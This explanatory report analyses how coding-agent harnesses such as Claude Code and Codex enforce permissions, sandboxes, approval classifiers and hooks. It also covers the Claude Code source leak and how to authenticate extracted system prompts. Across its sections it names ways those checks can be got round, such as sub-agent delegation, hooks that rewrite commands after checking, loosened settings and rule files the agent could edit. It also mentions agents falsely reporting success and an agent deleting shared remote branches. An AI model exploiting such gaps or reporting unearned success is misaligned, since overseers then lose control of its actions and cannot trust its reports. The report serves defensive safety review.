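# Inferring a developer's safety practice from its agent harness code, permission logic and system prompts

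## What a harness is and what its code can show

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. It reads and edits files, runs commands, searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into actions. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses for coding agents.

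The harness also determines which actions run, which need a person's approval and which never run. Outsiders therefore study harnesses to judge how seriously a developer takes safety. They can do this because OpenAI develops Codex in the open, the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, and people have published or extracted the system prompts of many products.

Here, an artifact is any piece of a developer's work that a reviewer can inspect, such as source code, a system prompt, a configuration file or a commit history (the record of changes to the code). Anthropic also uses the word for a web page that Claude Code publishes, but this section does not use it in that sense. Safety practice is what a developer does to prevent harm from its systems: the safeguards it builds, how it tests and maintains them, and whether it uses them in its own work. Reviewers can easily draw conclusions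 about safety practice from artifacts too quickly.

### How a model becomes an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic's glossary uses the word the same way, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Many engineers say "scaffolding" instead. *Harness Engineering* uses "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but this report treats the words as synonyms because the slight difference doesn't matter to a safety review. An evaluation harness is a separate thing that runs a whole agent against a set of test tasks and grades the results.

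*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. The model must reason, act and observe in a loop. It must have tools to perceive and change something outside itself. The software must manage what text the model sees. And at least one control must work even if the model disobeys. Code that refuses a delete command meets this last condition, but a line in the prompt telling the model not to delete files does not, since it works only if the model complies. De Macedo insists on this condition because agents sometimes report a success that never happened, and telling them not to is a weak remedy.

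A reviewer who finds that a product has some control outside the model still knows very little about how good that control is. A cap on the number of steps is enough to count, and Barbaste and colleagues describe a research harness of about 100 lines whose main safeguards are limits on cost and steps.

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop through the source code of one version of Anthropic's product. The harness gathers the text the model needs and sends it. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness checks the request against its permissions, runs the tool if they allow it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the turn normally ends.

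The model itself never opens a file or reaches the network. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that even a model manipulated by an attacker cannot override the checks, because the checks run in separate code. They are right, but a manipulated model can still request a harmful action that the checks permit.

### One request, step by step

Liu and colleagues follow one example through their paper, in which a user types "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts". A test is a small program that checks whether other code works correctly. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a very similar example, and together the two show when each safeguard acts.

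Each time the model runs, the harness puts the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, before the user's text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's system prompt covers how the model should use tools, behave safely and format its answers.

The model will probably begin by asking to run `npm test`, a command that runs the project's tests. The harness first looks for a permission rule, which is enforced by code outside the model and allows a proposed action, denies it or sends it to a person. Many users have a rule that allows `npm test`, so the command can run without a question. If no rule decides the request, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting that determines how many proposed actions need approval and who or what gives it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a question on the screen. In auto mode, the request goes to an approval classifier, a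 second model that decides in place of the user whether a proposed action may run (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

An approved command may still run inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. The operating system or a container (an isolated environment for running programs) enforces these limits. Approval and isolation are independent, so a command can have permission to run but no access to most of the disk. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network, because a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys if it had unrestricted network access, and could break out of the sandbox and regain network access if it had unrestricted file access.

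The test output goes back to the model, which reads the error, searches for and reads the relevant source files, and proposes an edit. The edit goes through the same permission check, but the outcome may differ because Claude Code's "accept edits" mode allows file changes while still requiring approval for most commands. The model then requests another test run and, once the tests pass, replies in plain text, which ends the loop.

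If the harness had refused one of these steps, the task might still have continued. Liu and colleagues found that the model receives the reason for a denial and looks for a safer way to do the same job. So a reviewer has to examine what happens after a refusal as well as the refusal itself.

### The seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide every harness into seven subsystems. The roles in the table are theirs. The remarks on safety are an interpretation.

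| Subsystem | Role | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, stops, and recovers from failures | Can cap steps, time and cost |
| LLM integration | Connects to the model provider and assembles the prompt | Delivers the system prompt |
| Tools and actions | Defines and executes what the agent can do, above all file editing | Sets the outer limit of what the agent can attempt |
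| Memory and context | Rations the text the model sees and keeps knowledge between sessions | Can lose a user's instruction or carry hostile text forward |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what never runs; isolates execution | Holds most of the explicit safeguards |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates sub-agents (helper agents that take on part of a task) | Settles what a sub-agent may do |
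| Extensibility | Lets users and outside developers add tools, settings and plug-ins | Can add checks, or bring in outside code |

A reviewer who reads only the safety and permissions code will miss relevant decisions elsewhere in the harness, such as in orchestration. A sub-agent working in the background cannot ask the user for permission, so the code has to handle those requests another way. Barbaste and colleagues report that Claude Code denies them. If it approved them instead, an agent could bypass the permission system by delegating to a background sub-agent.

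A harness that users can extend may also have restrictions that don't appear in the developer's code. In Claude Code, for example, users can define hooks, which are handlers that the harness runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool runs. An organisation can use a hook to block actions that the built-in rules would allow.

The memory subsystem also affects safety. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A user who typed "leave the production database alone" early in the conversation is then relying on the summary to include that instruction, unless a permission rule enforces it.

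### One version, many switches

Reviewers usually work from a source snapshot, the source code of one version at one date. Liu and colleagues used a snapshot of Claude Code version 2.1.88, which has about 1,884 files and 512,000 lines. Barbaste and colleagues still had only the March source when they published their study in July 2026, although users could by then download version 2.1.206. For that reason, they call Claude Code the weakest part of their study in terms of reproducibility.

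Even in the right version of the source, some of the code may not run. A feature flag is a switch that turns code on or off, either when someone builds the program or remotely while it runs. A build-time flag named `TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER` controls whether Claude Code includes its approval classifier. Liu and colleagues note that if the flag is false, the build leaves the classifier out. Two programs built from the same source can therefore have different safeguards.

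Source code shows structure, control flow (which steps run in which order and under what conditions), dependencies and the presence of flags. Liu and colleagues write that it "cannot confirm design intent, enabled production flags, runtime prevalence, or unshipped behavior". Their example of unshipped behavior is KAIROS, a background agent in the Claude Code source that wakes at intervals and decides whether to act. They could read its code but could not confirm that any production build had it switched on.

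### Six questions about any safeguard

A reviewer who finds a safeguard can ask six different things about it, and reviews often run them together:

1. Does the safeguard exist in the code?
2. Is it switched on in what users run?
3. Which actions does it cover?
4. Does it work?
5. Does the developer use it in its own internal work?
6. Why did the developer build it?

The ordering is this report's own, not an established standard. Evidence on one question may affect the likely answer to the next, since a developer that turns a safeguard on for everyone has more reason to make it work, but each question still needs its own evidence. Claude Code's approval classifier illustrates how much that evidence differs between questions.

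The easiest thing to establish from code is that a component exists. Liu and colleagues found the classifier in a file called `yoloClassifier.ts`, which establishes that version 2.1.88 included it. Failing to find a component is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist, because part of a product can run on the developer's servers. In auto mode, for instance, Anthropic also uses a server-side probe to scan the results of tool calls for suspicious content. A reviewer with only the code from the user's machine could easily conclude that no such scan existed.

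Whether users have the classifier switched on depends on releases and on their own habits, and it changed several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for one plan, and an update to the post on 10 July made it generally available. It later became the default on four plans. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. A snapshot of the code from March could not have shown these later changes.

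Default settings also don't show how widely a safeguard is used, since one that is available to everyone can still be absent from a large share of actual use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which skips most approval prompts.

A safeguard's coverage is the set of actions that pass through it. The classifier reviews most actions, but not all. Anthropic states that the sandbox restricts only the commands that the agent runs through three tools (Bash, PowerShell and Monitor), not the rest of the session. The statement "Claude Code has a sandbox" is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the whole agent runs inside one.

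Whether a safeguard works takes measurement. The most useful figure is usually the false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through:

false-negative rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions

A classifier's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets run. If a classifier sees 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and lets 10 of the harmful ones run, its false-negative rate is 10%, even though those ten are only 0.1% of all the actions it saw. Reading source code cannot produce this number, and Barbaste and colleagues say that they studied how harnesses are structured and did not measure them running.

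Usage data can mislead here as well. Anthropic found that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise individual requests less. That is plausible, but most requests in ordinary coding are presumably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The 3% figure does not measure how many harmful requests users approved.

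The code provides only limited evidence about internal use. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier loads one permissions template for outside users and has a separate one for Anthropic's staff. The developer therefore wrote different instructions for the two groups, but this does not establish which template is stricter or which mode employees actually work in.

Anthropic has given two reasons for building the classifier, convenience and safety. In its March announcement, it complained that constant approval requests stop a user from starting a large task and walking away. On safety, Liu and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and they present the classifier as a response to people who had stopped reading what they approved. Both reasons may well be true, but nothing in `yoloClassifier.ts` could show which weighed more. Liu and colleagues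 accept a developer's published explanations as evidence of what it intended for the product, but warn that the explanations may not match the implementation.

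## Establishing what code or prompt you have

A reviewer can't answer any of the six questions about a safeguard without first knowing what they are reading. A file on GitHub labelled "system prompt" may hold the text a product uses today, the text it used a year ago, or something a model invented when a user asked for its instructions. The first step is therefore to record five things about the artifact, before drawing any conclusion about the developer:

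- where it came from, including any copies between the developer and the reviewer
- which version it is
- when the developer released it and when the reviewer obtained it
- which parts are missing
- what connects it to the product that people actually run

The record should also include a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Two reviewers can then confirm that they have the same file.

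### Four kinds of artifact

Most reviews use one of four kinds of artifact, and each leaves different gaps in the record.

| Artifact | Example | What a reviewer can usually establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source release | Codex | Exact version, licence and change history | Which flags are on, and what runs on the developer's servers |
| Leaked source snapshot | Claude Code 2.1.88 | How one version works on the user's computer | Flags, servers, later versions, and whether a copy is unaltered |
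| Published prompt | Anthropic's prompts for its Claude apps | Wording that the developer acknowledges, with a date | Whether the text is complete and current |
| Extracted prompt | A hidden prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5 service | Text that the developer did not publish | Whether the wording is exact, and whether it is a system prompt at all |

An open-source release is the easiest to identify. Barbaste and colleagues studied Codex at release `rust-v0.144.1`, so anyone can download the same code and check their claims. For Claude Code they had to rely on a circulated copy. They note that Rombaut left Claude Code out of a similar study of thirteen open-source agents because it had no published source. Either choice is defensible, but researchers who use a leaked copy have to explain which one they used.

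### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public software registry. Before a release, a bundler normally packs the source code into a form that runs but is hard to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the packed code back to the original. Anthropic left the source map in the package for version 2.1.88.

According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, Chaofan Shou soon found the file, which pointed to a zip archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. The leak exposed the 512,000 lines of code that Liu and colleagues later studied. The news broke on 31 March 2026, but *Inside Claude Code*, a DeepLearning.AI article, dates the release to 30 March. Time zones might explain the difference, but a careful record would include both dates.

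Accounts also differ on where the source code was. InfoQ (2026) agrees with Axios that the map referred to an archive, while AkitaOnRails (2026), a developer's blog, describes map files as containing every original file, comment and system prompt. The difference matters because a source map comes from one particular build, whereas an archive on a server could in principle hold a slightly different revision.

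Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, generates source maps by default, and Trend Micro attributes the leak to an exclusion list that didn't cover them. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, rejected an early theory that a known Bun bug was to blame, saying the bug affected a development server that Claude Code doesn't use.

Anthropic confirmed that a release had included "some internal source code" but said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The security researcher Roy Paz suggests in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) that someone took a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

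Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright holders ask a website to remove copies of their work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including one that belonged to a developer, Theo, and contained no leaked code. According to Analytics Insight, Anthropic then withdrew its request for all but one repository and 96 forks (linked copies of a repository). Anthropic explained that the takedown had reached further than it intended because the repository it named belonged to a network connected to its own public Claude Code repository.

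*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) and *Claude Code Leak* (heise online) both describe 8,100 separate notices or requests. This is probably a misreading, because Anthropic's explanation refers to a single notice, and GitHub sometimes applies one notice to a whole network of forks.

Anthropic had done so a year earlier, after a previous leak. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025 and that Anthropic then removed the software. GitHub's archive of takedown notices supports this. In a notice filed under 10 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) named one copy of Claude Code, and GitHub applied the notice to a network of 438 repositories. In another notice under the same date, Anthropic (2025) named a project whose own description said it was built from code "extracted from the official Claude Code package".

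The notices confirm that extracted code was circulating by early March 2025, but not how it got out. According to InfoQ, some 2025 versions reportedly included full source maps. If so, Anthropic made much the same mistake twice in about thirteen months. That would be fair evidence of a weakness in its release checks, but very little evidence of how well Claude Code's safeguards work.

### What the leak left out

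The leak exposed only the harness, including system prompts, unfinished features and, according to Axios, internal data on model performance. It did not include the model's weights, the numbers set during training that a model needs to run. Heise online also reports that the leak revealed the software around models such as Opus and Sonnet, not how the models work.

The leak also didn't include the code that runs on Anthropic's servers. Paz worried that the leak revealed non-public details of internal systems, such as the interfaces programs use to communicate with them. That concern is reasonable, but a reviewer can see that Claude Code sends a request to a server without knowing what the server does with it.

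An npm package contains the files for one version, without their change history. A reviewer who finds a permission check there can't tell from the package alone when the developer added it or whether an incident prompted it.

A complete record for this artifact would name the npm package and the mirror the reviewer copied the files from, give the version (2.1.88) and release date (30 or 31 March 2026), and state that the server code is missing. The files are strong evidence about the product people were running if they installed that version, but weak evidence if they installed a later one.

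### Why the running product may differ

Other parts of Claude Code besides the approval classifier depend on build-time flags. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several undisclosed features were controlled by flags that compile to "false" in the published package. Build settings also affect which tools the agent has. Liu and colleagues found that the model may have as few as three tools in a simple mode or more than 40 in a full internal build, and that one configuration tool is only for Anthropic's staff. A reviewer who listed every tool in the source would therefore overstate what a customer's agent can do.

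A reader can also mistake a released feature for an unreleased one. Axios describes dozens of flags for features that appeared complete but unreleased, yet one of its examples, remote control of Claude from a phone or browser, had already rolled out. A flag in the source isn't evidence that a feature is off, so a reader who finds one still needs to check whether the feature is on.

Remote flags make this harder. Two people running the same version on the same day may get different behaviour, and reading the code won't explain the difference because the flags' values aren't in it.

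The developer's servers can also add to what the model receives. In *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a page from a software developer's blog, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside programs use the model. GPT-5 answered correctly although Willison had not supplied the date. OpenAI had apparently inserted it, probably as part of a hidden prompt. Someone who read only the program that sent the request would not have found that text.

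Later releases can also overturn a finding quickly. Barbaste and colleagues kept copies of eight harnesses from April 2026 and compared all but Claude Code with their July versions. Three of the April observations needed substantial revision. They also found that rules about the agent's behaviour were moving from prompts into configuration, so a reviewer who compared only the prompts might wrongly conclude that the developer had dropped a rule.

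### How to check the link to the product

The simplest check is to compare the source with the package that users install. Bundlers often rename variables but usually leave error messages and tool names unchanged, so a reviewer can search the package for a distinctive phrase from the source. If the phrase is missing, the build probably left that code out. If it is there, the code shipped, although a flag may still keep it from running. With an open-source harness, a reviewer can also build the program from the tagged release and compare it with the official download, though the two may differ for harmless reasons, such as a different compiler version.

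A reviewer can also record live requests by logging what the harness sends to the model provider from their own computer and account. These requests normally include the system prompt and tool descriptions. The log is much better evidence of what the product does than a source snapshot, but it covers only one account, version and moment, and it misses anything the provider adds on its servers. It may contain login keys and private files, so the reviewer should use an empty test project. They should also check that the provider's terms allow the recording.

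Comparing versions can save a lot of work. A reviewer who has the source code of an older version, and the installed packages of both that version and the current one, can compare the packages to see which findings need rechecking. If the code for a permission check hasn't changed, the earlier reading of it probably still holds, although its flags may have changed. If the developer has rewritten the code, the reviewer should report the old finding with its version number and make no claim about the current product.

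### Which developers publish their prompts

Chat products often have no public source code, so the published prompt matters more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and one of its indicators covers the publication of system prompts. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The previous edition covered eight companies and listed the same two as publishing their prompts.

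Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. These prompts do not apply to its API. They also omit the descriptions of the model's tools, as Willison pointed out in 2025 and the institute found again in 2026. This is a serious omission for a safety review because those descriptions often contain the instructions for what the model may do with a tool. A quotation from "the Sonnet 4.5 prompt" is also ambiguous without a date, because the institute counted one update to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt in its earlier edition and three in the later one.

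xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, where the institute found that the last update dated from December 2025. The text there has not always matched the product. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, and Willison's best guess was that two lines in the published prompt were responsible. Two days later, Willison added that xAI had blamed different text, including an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison's guess was sensible given the evidence, but the evidence was incomplete. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

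The institute's indicator can also mislead readers interested in coding agents. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba all get negative entries, yet each has released the source of a coding harness, where a reviewer can read at least part of the product's instructions. Anthropic and xAI, the two companies with positive entries, keep their coding harnesses closed, as Barbaste and colleagues recorded in July 2026. A developer can be open about its chat product and closed about its coding agent, or the reverse, so a reviewer should check the particular product.

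Regulation may not make many more prompts public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have all signed, yet the institute found no published prompts for their deployed models.

### Authenticating an extracted prompt

When a developer doesn't publish a prompt, people often try to extract it from the model. The text they get may be real, partly real or invented. The most basic test is to repeat the attempt, since invented text is likely to change each time. Willison got the same text from several different attempts to extract the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, and concluded that it was probably genuine.

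*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested extracted prompts for repetition and for agreement across methods. In one case it also compared the extracted prompt with text taken from the Claude Code package and found a similarity in meaning of 0.94, though the wording differed. An extraction of this quality can support a claim that a prompt tells a sub-agent not to modify files, but not a claim about whether the prompt said "must" or "should".

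Several attempts to extract a prompt can also agree because the model is repeating a public document, so agreement is weaker evidence when the model has web access or when similar text is already public. In one case, a user seemed to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, but Willison noted that the model might instead have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

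Independent details help in judging whether an extracted prompt is accurate. After Tommy Hughes extracted what looked like the hidden GPT-5 prompt, Willison searched GitHub for an unusual word in it, "oververbosity", and found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. The extracted text set oververbosity to 3, and GPT-5 separately described its setting as about 3 out of 10. Willison suspected that the text was accurate but could not confirm it, which seems like the right level of confidence.

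The best evidence that a text is authentic is a match with one the developer published, or the developer's direct confirmation. The reviewer still has to identify what kind of document it is. The Future of Life Institute describes a text of about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) that someone extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that this "soul document" was authentic, but it had used the document to train the model, not as a system prompt. The model could reproduce the text because training had stored it in the weights. A reviewer who presented an accurate copy as a system prompt would still be wrong about how Anthropic used it.

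### When open code closes

Access to source code can also end. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and modify the code. In May 2026 it announced a move to a successor, Antigravity CLI, and on 18 June it ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers, though some enterprise customers kept access and updates. Barbaste and colleagues report that Antigravity CLI is closed-source. They describe Gemini CLI 0.50.0, the version they studied, as the last major open-source version of that line.

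The old code is still useful for studying what Google built up to mid-2026, and for reviewing what enterprise customers run if the version matches. It is poor evidence about Antigravity CLI, because Google may have kept, improved or removed the permission rules, and reviewers have no source code to check. Closing the code doesn't by itself show that Google's safeguards got worse.

### Legal and ethical questions

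Anthropic still owns the copyright in the leaked code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that they used only publicly available material and did not intend to infringe anyone's rights. Their statement is reasonable, but the code's public availability does not give others permission to copy it. Copyright generally protects how a program is written rather than the methods it uses, so describing how a permission check works is less risky than republishing the file. The law varies between countries, and trade secret law and terms of service may also apply, so an organisation should take legal advice before basing a review on leaked code.

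The main ethical concern is harm to users. Paz warned that details from the leak could help sophisticated attackers get around existing safeguards. A reviewer can reduce that risk by naming the file and describing its behaviour instead of posting the code, and by reporting any vulnerability privately to the developer first. The case for using the material is that millions of people may rely on safeguards that only the developer could otherwise inspect, and that once the code is public, attackers can read it whether or not reviewers do. That argument supports analysing the code carefully, but not hosting another copy.

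## Reading the permission logic

Once a reviewer knows which version of a harness they have, they can read the code that decides what the agent may do. That code is usually spread across many files, and a reviewer who reads them one by one can easily miss how they fit together. It is better to pick one potentially harmful action and trace it from the model's output to the point where it runs or is blocked.

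Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a good example, adapted from the company's internal log of agent mistakes. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a version control system, a branch is a separate line of work. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers and share remote branches through a server such as GitHub. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

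In this example, colleagues could have lost work even though the command was ordinary, the agent was trying to help, and nothing looked like an attack.

### The route through Claude Code 2.1.88

Liu and colleagues name the source file behind each step, so anyone with the same snapshot can check their account.

Before the model proposes anything, the harness assembles the list of tools to offer it and removes every tool that a rule denies outright. If an organisation has denied Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, the harness never offers it to the model. A narrower rule, such as one against `git push`, leaves Bash on the list and takes effect later.

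Suppose Bash is available and the model proposes a `git push` command, which can upload work or delete branches on the server. When the code in `permissions.ts` looks for a matching rule, it gives deny rules priority over ask rules, and ask rules priority over allow rules. A deny rule applies even if an allow rule is more specific, so denying all `git push` commands prevents branch deletion whatever else the user has allowed. A user who added an allow rule for `git push` so that the agent could upload its work has probably permitted branch deletion too, without meaning to.

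Hooks, which are checks that users supply, can also intervene. A hook that runs before a tool can deny the deletion, force the harness to ask the user, or rewrite the command. If it returns "allow", later deny rules and safety checks still apply. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about the order. Their description of the pipeline puts this hook before the rules, but their simplified code for the agent loop puts it after the permission check. If a hook rewrites a command after the check, the harness could run something that was never checked against the rules, so a reviewer should confirm the order in the source code rather than rely on a diagram.

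If no rule or hook decides the matter, the result depends on the permission mode:

| Mode | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| `plan` | The user has to approve a plan before the agent carries it out |
| `default` (Manual) | The user gets a question |
| `acceptEdits` | The user gets a question, because this mode approves file edits and a few file commands, but not git |
| `auto` | The approval classifier decides |
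| `dontAsk` | The harness refuses it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs, unless a built-in safety check applies |

The entry for `dontAsk` comes from Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, which recommends the mode for restricted environments. Liu and colleagues describe it only as "No prompting, but deny rules are still enforced", and rank it as less safe than auto mode. Unless Anthropic changed the mode after March, that ranking is wrong. "No prompting" can mean that the harness refuses every action it would have asked about, or that it runs them all, so a reviewer has to find out which.

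The table also leaves out a possible shortcut. A flag named `BASH_CLASSIFIER` turns on a classifier that starts assessing a shell command early. If the classifier confidently approves the command before a time limit, the command runs without asking the user. The snapshot cannot show whether this flag was on in the product, so the code does not establish that Manual mode always asks.

In auto mode, the main classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. Anthropic says the classifier would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. That describes the intended behavior, and Anthropic's own tests found that the classifier misses some actions of this kind.

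After approval, a command may run in a sandbox, which is optional in Claude Code. `shouldUseSandbox.ts` checks whether the sandbox is on, whether this command is set to bypass it, and whether the command is on an exclusion list. A sandbox that blocks access to the git server would stop the deletion. But if the user has allowed access to that server so the agent can upload work, the deletion can reach it too.

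### The route through Codex CLI

In Codex, the sandbox mode controls what a command can reach, and the approval policy separately controls when the agent must ask for permission. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described the usual setup, in which commands can write only inside the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders) and have no network access, and Codex asks before exceeding these limits.

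*Codex Source Dive (V)*, a post on a personal blog, traces a shell command through Codex's source code. The post is undated, but Codex is open source, so a reviewer can check each step against a particular release.

The file `shell.rs` turns the model's command into a structured request that includes the working folder, network setting and permissions. Next, `exec_policy.rs` classifies the command as `Skip`, `NeedsApproval` or `Forbidden`. A `Skip` command needs no approval at this stage, but the sandbox can still confine it. Finally, `orchestrator.rs` obtains any approval, chooses the sandbox, runs the command, and determines whether a failed command can be retried.

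Suppose the policy returns `Skip` for the branch deletion. The command starts inside the sandbox and fails because it can't reach the server. Deleting a local branch would fail too, because Git keeps its records in the `.git` folder, which the default sandbox makes read-only even though it is inside the workspace. Both deletions therefore need permission to run outside the sandbox. The sandbox does not distinguish deleting the local branch, which the user probably wanted, from deleting the branch on the server, which could hurt colleagues, so whoever reviews the request has to notice the difference.

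OpenAI makes the user the reviewer by default, but users can choose a second Codex agent instead, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. This agent reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It has more evidence about where a branch name came from than Anthropic's classifier does, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. Its default policy is public, so outsiders can read how OpenAI tells it to treat destructive actions. The policy requires enough authorisation from the user for a high-risk action, and "clean up old branches" is weak authorisation for deleting shared work.

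If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Barbaste and colleagues use Codex as their example of the most extensive safety subsystem among the eleven harnesses, because it combines policy rules, a reviewer model and a sandbox for three operating systems. Each operating system enforces the sandbox differently, so a test on a Mac doesn't establish how Codex behaves on Windows.

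### Questions to ask at each step

The two routes suggest questions that apply to any harness. The last column gives the kind of claim that a favourable answer supports, and each claim covers only the version and configuration examined.

| Step | Question | What a favourable answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools can the model see? | The agent cannot call certain tools at all |
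| Rules | Which rule wins when several match? | A prohibition holds whatever else the user allows |
| No matching rule | Does an unrecognised action run, stop or go to a reviewer? | The harness is cautious about actions nobody foresaw |
| Hooks | Do the checks see the action in its final form? | The rules apply to what actually runs |
| Classifier or reviewer | What happens if it crashes or times out? | A fault in the check does not become an approval |
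| Sandbox | Is it on by default, and who can approve a retry outside it? | A mistaken approval can do only limited damage |
| Settings | Who can loosen each check? | The check still holds if a particular person or file is untrustworthy |
| Sub-agents | Which limits carry over? | Delegating a task does not widen the agent's permissions |
| Startup | When does each check become active? | The protection covers the whole session |

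### Unrecognised actions and failed checks

When an action matches no rule, Claude Code sends it to the user or the classifier, depending on the mode. Auto mode skips the classifier for read-only actions and most edits inside the project. Anthropic had already described asking the user on a security page from September 2025, so this was not new in the leaked version. Codex normally lets an unrecognised command run inside the sandbox. Both designs are reasonable, but asking works only if the user reads the question, and the sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, which usually includes the user's uncommitted work.

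A permission check can also hit an error or time out before it gives an answer. It "fails closed" if the action then stops, and "fails open" if the action goes ahead. A reviewer can tell which by looking at what the code returns in those cases, since the normal path through the function won't show it.

Anthropic's November documentation states that Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no decision. The exception is the classifier's review of a sub-agent's work, which happens before the parent agent reads the sub-agent's report. If the classifier is unavailable for that review, the parent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. The sub-agent has already acted at that point, so withholding the report would not undo anything it had deleted.

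OpenAI says that errors in Codex's automatic reviewer fail closed and that an action does not run after a timeout. But *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a blog post, reports that the Linux and Windows sandboxes used to allow access to some locations when they could not work out whether a rule covered them, and that version 0.150.0 changed this to a refusal. The post relies on another blog for this, so a reviewer should confirm it in OpenAI's release notes. A report that says a harness fails closed should name the check and the version, because the behavior can differ between checks and between versions.

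In both products, a command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it. The reviewer should find out who approves the retry and whether an earlier, more general approval already covers it. Claude Code has a strict setting that turns these retries off.

### Who can loosen the rules

A safeguard protects against different people depending on who can change it. A safeguard that users can switch off may protect a careful user from the agent's mistakes, but it gives an employer little assurance about careless staff.

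Users of Claude Code can add allow rules and choose a looser mode, but deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips most prompts. Administrators can remove auto mode or bypass mode for everyone in the organisation. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and it writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions.

Project files need particular attention because they come with code that other people wrote. Anthropic lets a project's settings specify the starting mode for a terminal session, but ignores them if they specify auto mode or bypass mode. A stranger's repository therefore can't use this setting to remove most of the permission prompts. It can still select `acceptEdits`, which is looser than Manual, so Anthropic limits how far a project file can loosen permissions but doesn't prevent it entirely.

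Codex users can also turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. An administrator can prevent this, and OpenAI gives an example of a managed setting that permits only the two confined sandbox modes. The administrator's reviewer policy also takes precedence over a user's own. One settings file may not be enough to tell which limits apply. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex has an older and a newer system of settings, and that an older sandbox setting in any loaded file normally overrides the newer system. A strict profile in the new format could therefore have no effect.

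The agent might also change the rules, since they often sit in files it could otherwise edit. Both developers guard against this. Codex's default sandbox makes the `.codex` folder read-only. In Claude Code, an ordinary allow rule in the settings does not pre-approve changes to most of the `.claude` folder.

### Sub-agents and startup

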